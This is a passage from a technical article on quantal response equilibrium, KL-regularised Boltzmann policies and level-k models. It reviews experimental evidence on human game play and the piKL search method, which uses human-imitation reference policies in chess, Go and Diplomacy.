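The second row does not change because the KL costs of successive choices add up to the KL cost of the combined choice. Game theory's invariance principle holds that such changes of presentation should not affect play. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* uses the error account, so its predictions systematically violate this principle. These predictions match some experimental findings by Schotter and colleagues on games that differ only in presentation. The match is evidence against an information cost with a fixed default over final outcomes, but not against one whose default is reset at each step.

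The same paper reanalyses data from the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing to "take" or "pass". In the version that Goeree and colleagues describe, player A gets $4 and B gets $1 if A takes immediately. If A passes and B takes, A gets $2 and B gets $8. The amounts grow with each pass. Reasoning backwards from the last stage implies that A should take at once, but fewer than 10% of first movers in the laboratory did.

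Passing can be worthwhile when the other player makes errors. Suppose there are four decisions, both amounts double and change hands with every pass, and a final pass gives A $64 and B $16. With β = 0.2 per dollar, B takes 96% of the time at the last decision and A takes 76% of the time at the third. The chance of these later passes is valuable enough that B takes only 38% of the time at the second decision and A only 24% at the first. The 1998 paper concludes that such errors can account for behaviour that researchers had attributed to altruism. In this short example, however, no single β for both players makes A take less than 23% of the time at the first decision, so errors may not be the whole explanation.

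If each player also subtracts a penalty for the effort of its own future decisions, A's probability of taking at the first stage rises from 24% to 27%, because taking ends the game and avoids that effort. The difference is small, so the two accounts are hard to tell apart in this game. Goeree and colleagues cite an experiment with potential payoffs in the thousands of dollars, where people took earlier than usual but far from always at the first stage. With β fixed at 0.2 per dollar, a Boltzmann policy would almost certainly take at once with stakes that high. People seem to become less sensitive to each dollar as the amounts grow.

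### What would count against the model

McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the logit form of QRE to several experiments in 1995, and other researchers have since fitted it to auctions, bargaining and coordination games. QRE often fits much better than Nash equilibrium. Some improvement is guaranteed, however, because Nash play is the limit of QRE as β grows and the researcher chooses the best-fitting β. Haile and colleagues add that formal tests were uncommon and that many papers judged the fit by eye.

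In their main and more serious objection, they prove that QRE can fit any behaviour that gives every action a positive probability, in any finite game, if a researcher can freely choose the distribution of the random terms. This remains true if the terms must be independent across actions, or if they must all have the same distribution but may be correlated.

In an example from Goeree and colleagues, one action pays 1 and another pays 2. The second payoff has no error, while the error added to the first is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. The average error is zero, yet the person takes the worse action 90% of the time.

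Goeree and colleagues reply that nearly all applications assume errors that are both independent and identically distributed, which rules out such constructions. With two actions, the one with the higher expected payoff must then have a probability of at least one half. The running example, with payoffs (2, −1) and (−1, 1), shows how much this excludes. The player does better with row 1 when the opponent chooses column 1 more than 40% of the time, and the opponent does better with column 1 when the player chooses row 1 less than 40% of the time. Only two kinds of behaviour satisfy both conditions:

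- The player chooses row 1 more than half the time, and the opponent chooses column 1 between 40% and 50% of the time.
- The player chooses row 1 between 40% and 50% of the time, and the opponent chooses column 1 less than 40% of the time.

Together these cover 9% of all possible pairs of probabilities. The logit form can fit every pair in that 9% if the two agents may have different inverse temperatures, as in the 2018 method. If they must share one inverse temperature β, it can fit only pairs on a single curve from (0.5, 0.5) to the Nash equilibrium at (0.4, 0.4). So the objection does not apply to the logit form here, though a second free parameter makes the test much weaker.

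The logit form rules out more behaviour in some games than in others. Haile and colleagues point to a game that McKelvey and Palfrey studied, in which each player has three actions. Above a certain β, one action has almost no probability, but the other two can split the rest in nearly any proportion that gives the Nash action at least half. A good fit in that game is therefore only weak evidence for QRE.

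Keeping β fixed while the payoffs change is a stronger test, and the results are mixed. Haile and colleagues cite a study by Capra and colleagues in which one error distribution explained how play changed between versions of the traveller's dilemma. But Goeree, Holt and Palfrey formally rejected a fixed distribution in one of their own studies, and Camerer, Ho and Chong found that it predicted poorly across different games. In asymmetric 2×2 games, McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber needed a separate β for each player. Other studies found that the best-fitting β changed as players gained experience.

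### Twelve games played 200 times

Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games*, compared QRE with other models of imperfect play on 12 games whose only Nash equilibrium is mixed, as in the running example. Six of the games were constant-sum and six were not. Each of 108 separate groups of eight people played one game for 200 rounds, with opponents changing at random.

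Selten and Chmura required QRE to use the same β in all 12 games, because no theory relates β to the structure of a game. The three other alternatives to Nash equilibrium explain departures from it in different ways:

- In action-sampling equilibrium, a person recalls seven of the other side's choices and plays the best reply to them.
- In payoff-sampling equilibrium, a person recalls six payoffs from each of their own actions and chooses the action with the higher total.
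- In impulse balance equilibrium, a person shifts towards whichever action would have paid more in the last round, and counts losses double.

Limited memory can produce choices that a Boltzmann policy cannot. Suppose that in the running example the opponent chooses column 1 with probability 0.391, which makes row 1 slightly worse for the player. A Boltzmann player with β = 1 chooses row 1 with probability 0.489. A player who looks at seven of the opponent's past choices picks row 1 if column 1 appears at least three times, which happens with probability 0.56. This player therefore chooses the worse row more than half the time.

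Selten and Chmura ranked impulse balance first, followed by payoff sampling, action sampling, QRE and Nash equilibrium, though the difference between the first two was not statistically significant. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree reanalysed the data in a comment with the same title, *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*. After correcting some errors, they found that Nash equilibrium clearly fitted worst and that the other four did about equally well. They also attributed much of impulse balance's performance in earlier experiments to its double counting of losses. When they added loss aversion to QRE and the two sampling models, all three did better than impulse balance.

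In a reply, also titled *Stationary concepts for experimental 2 X 2 games*, Selten, Chmura and Goerg maintained that both sampling models do better than QRE and that impulse balance does at least as well as QRE. Both sides' conclusions rank QRE above Nash equilibrium, but neither side's favor it over a model of limited memory. A short memory may also be the more natural limit for a game designer to build into an opponent, since people meet the same situations repeatedly and learn from them.

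### First choices in 2,416 games

People playing a game for the first time must predict what the other player will do by reasoning, not from past choices. Level-k models limit the number of steps in that reasoning. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player responds to level 0, a level-2 player responds to level 1, and so on. In the noisy version, each response is a Boltzmann policy.

With β = 1 in the running example, noisy players at levels 1, 2 and 3 choose row 1 with probabilities 0.622, 0.472 and 0.318, compared with 0.489 in the QRE. Higher levels do not approach the QRE because repeated replies do not converge at this β. A level-k player always believes that others reason one step less, whereas players in a QRE have correct beliefs.

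*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of these models. It starts from the noisy level-k model that Wright and Leyton-Brown used in the largest earlier meta-analysis, which covered one-seventeenth as many games. The researchers generated 2,416 two-by-two games with payoffs from 1 to 50 points, and 4,673 people recruited online in the US made 93,460 choices. Each person played 20 different games against changing opponents and saw no results until the end. The bonus was based on one randomly chosen game, with each point worth one cent.

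They measured each model's "completeness", which is its improvement over random guessing as a percentage of a neural network's improvement. The figures below come from the published paper and the supplement to its 2024 preprint.

| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| QRE with one β | 76.5% |
| Noisy level 1 | 77.5% |
| Noisy level 2 | 76.5% |
| QRE with risk aversion and separate beliefs about others' noise | 86% |
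| Noisy level 2 with the same additions | 86% |
| The same QRE, with noise and beliefs varying by game | 95% |
| The same level-2 model, with noise and beliefs varying by game | 96% |

A Boltzmann response with one β thus captures about three-quarters of the predictable variation, whether people are modelled as playing an equilibrium or as reasoning only one or two steps ahead. The choice between QRE and level-k matters much less than allowing people to misjudge how noisy others are. Once QRE includes that misjudgement, it is no longer an equilibrium in which beliefs match behaviour. The result is therefore evidence against the 2018 method's assumption that players share accurate knowledge of both inverse temperatures.

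Letting β vary by game accounts for most of the remaining gap. The level-2 model reached 94% when only people's own noise varied, and 74% when only their beliefs about others' noise varied. Zhu and colleagues had a neural network predict β from the payoffs and tested it on games left out of its training, so the variation must be at least partly systematic. A gain from fitting β freely to each game might mean little, because a free β could match any choice frequency that favours the better action.

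An index of complexity built from features of the payoffs explained about a third of the variation in noise. People chose more consistently when one equilibrium gave both players their highest payoffs. They were noisier when the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning to find, when the better action depended more on what the other person did, and when their own maximum payoff exceeded the other person's by more. A second experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 people confirmed that choices responded less to payoffs in games with a higher index. Response times and people's uncertainty about their choices also rose with the index, though the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.24.

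These results create two difficulties for a fixed β. First, noise also rose with the size and variance of a person's own payoffs, so β was lower where more points were at stake. As shown earlier, a fixed information budget would have this effect. Second, the time people spent does not fit KL divergence as a measure of effort. With a uniform reference, noisier choices have a lower divergence because they are closer to the default. If the divergence measured effort, people should have spent less time on complex games, where choices were noisier, but they spent slightly more. Each nat might take more effort in a complex game, but then β would again depend on the game.

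The experiment also has limits. Every game had at least one equilibrium in deterministic actions, so none was like the running example. The stakes were at most 50 cents, and participants had no chance to learn. A video game player who repeats the same situation hundreds of times is in some ways closer to Selten and Chmura's subjects than to these participants.

### Human habits as the reference policy

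The reference policy has been uniform so far, but people rarely start from random play. A chess player considers only a few of the legal moves, and β cannot describe the habit of someone who always presses the left button. A better reference policy could represent such habits, so that β represents only the effort beyond them.

The danger is that a freely chosen reference fits anything, just as freely chosen errors do. For any observed policy π and any β, the reference

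$$\rho(a)\propto\pi(a)\,e^{-\beta Q(a)}$$

reproduces π exactly. Suppose a person chooses an action worth 1 over an action worth 0 with probability 0.881. This could mean β = 2 with a uniform default, β = 0 with a default of 0.881, or β = 4 with a default of 0.119. The reference therefore has to come from data other than the choices it is meant to explain.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, learn it from records of human games. They train a neural network to imitate people, use it as the reference, and test predictions on separate games. Their method for simultaneous moves, piKL, gives each agent i the objective

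$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,\rho_i),$$

where u_i is the agent's own expected payoff, π₋ᵢ the other agents' policies, and λ_i = 1/β_i. With a uniform reference, this gives the usual QRE. Unlike the shared objective of the 2018 method, it leaves out the other agents' information costs.

The program finds its policy by simulating repeated play. Let ū_t(a) be the total payoff that action a would have earned in the rounds before t, divided by t. In round t, the agent uses

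$$\pi_t(a)\propto\exp\left(\frac{\bar u_t(a)+\frac1\beta\log\rho(a)}{\frac1\beta+\frac1{\eta t}}\right),$$

with learning rate η. As t grows, the term 1/(ηt) vanishes and the policy becomes proportional to ρ(a)exp(βū_t(a)), a Boltzmann policy with a human default. The program then plays the average of its policies over all rounds.

For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues instead used Monte Carlo tree search, a standard method that explores likely continuations before choosing a move. Earlier work had shown that it approximately maximises value minus a KL penalty, but with the arguments reversed, KL(ρ‖π). The best policy then has the form

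$$\pi(a)=\frac{\lambda\,\rho(a)}{c-Q(a)},$$

where c makes the probabilities sum to one. This is not a Boltzmann policy. With payoffs of 1 and 0, a uniform reference and λ = 0.5, it takes the better action with probability 0.809, compared with 0.881 for the Boltzmann form. The chess and Go results therefore support a human reference, not the exponential formula in particular.

In chess, the reference networks were three existing ones called Maia, each trained on about 10 million games between players of similar rating. In Go, Jacob and colleagues trained a network on about 73,000 professional games. The table shows how often each program's most probable move matched the person's move. The search used 50 simulated continuations, and the figures are for the best of five penalty strengths.

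| Players | Imitation alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% |

The gains are small, but the standard errors are at most about 0.1 points. Search also made the programs much stronger, with some settings winning more than 90% of games against imitation alone while still predicting people better than it did. The gain in prediction rose with the players' rating, and the best penalty was weaker for the strongest group. This fits the idea that better players depart further from habit when they see a reason to, which is roughly what a higher β should mean.

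Diplomacy, in which seven players move simultaneously, is a more direct test of piKL. Jacob and colleagues used the version without negotiation. On each turn, the program selected up to 30 likely actions for each player, estimated the outcomes with a network trained on human games, and ran piKL on the result. They measured how well each program predicted human moves in 226 games, and measured its strength by playing one copy of it against six copies of the imitator.

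With β = 10, piKL predicted people's orders about as well as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With β = 1,000, it scored about 5% higher than unpenalised search and predicted orders about 6% better. In games whose seven seats were filled at random from eight programs, the β = 1,000 version had the highest average score, 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for the best unpenalised search and 7.9% for imitation. Its lead over unpenalised search is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

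In Diplomacy, unlike chess and Go, adding the payoff term did not clearly improve predictions of human moves over imitation alone. The learned reference accounts for most of the predictive success, and the KL penalty mainly preserves it as the program becomes stronger. The estimates of β also mean something different from those in the laboratory games. With a uniform reference, β = 0 gives random play, but with a reference learned from people, it gives play that already includes their skill, their habits and many of their shared mistakes. Jacob and colleagues did not test their programs against people, but the online matches of Allie, the chess program described earlier, provide some evidence from such play.
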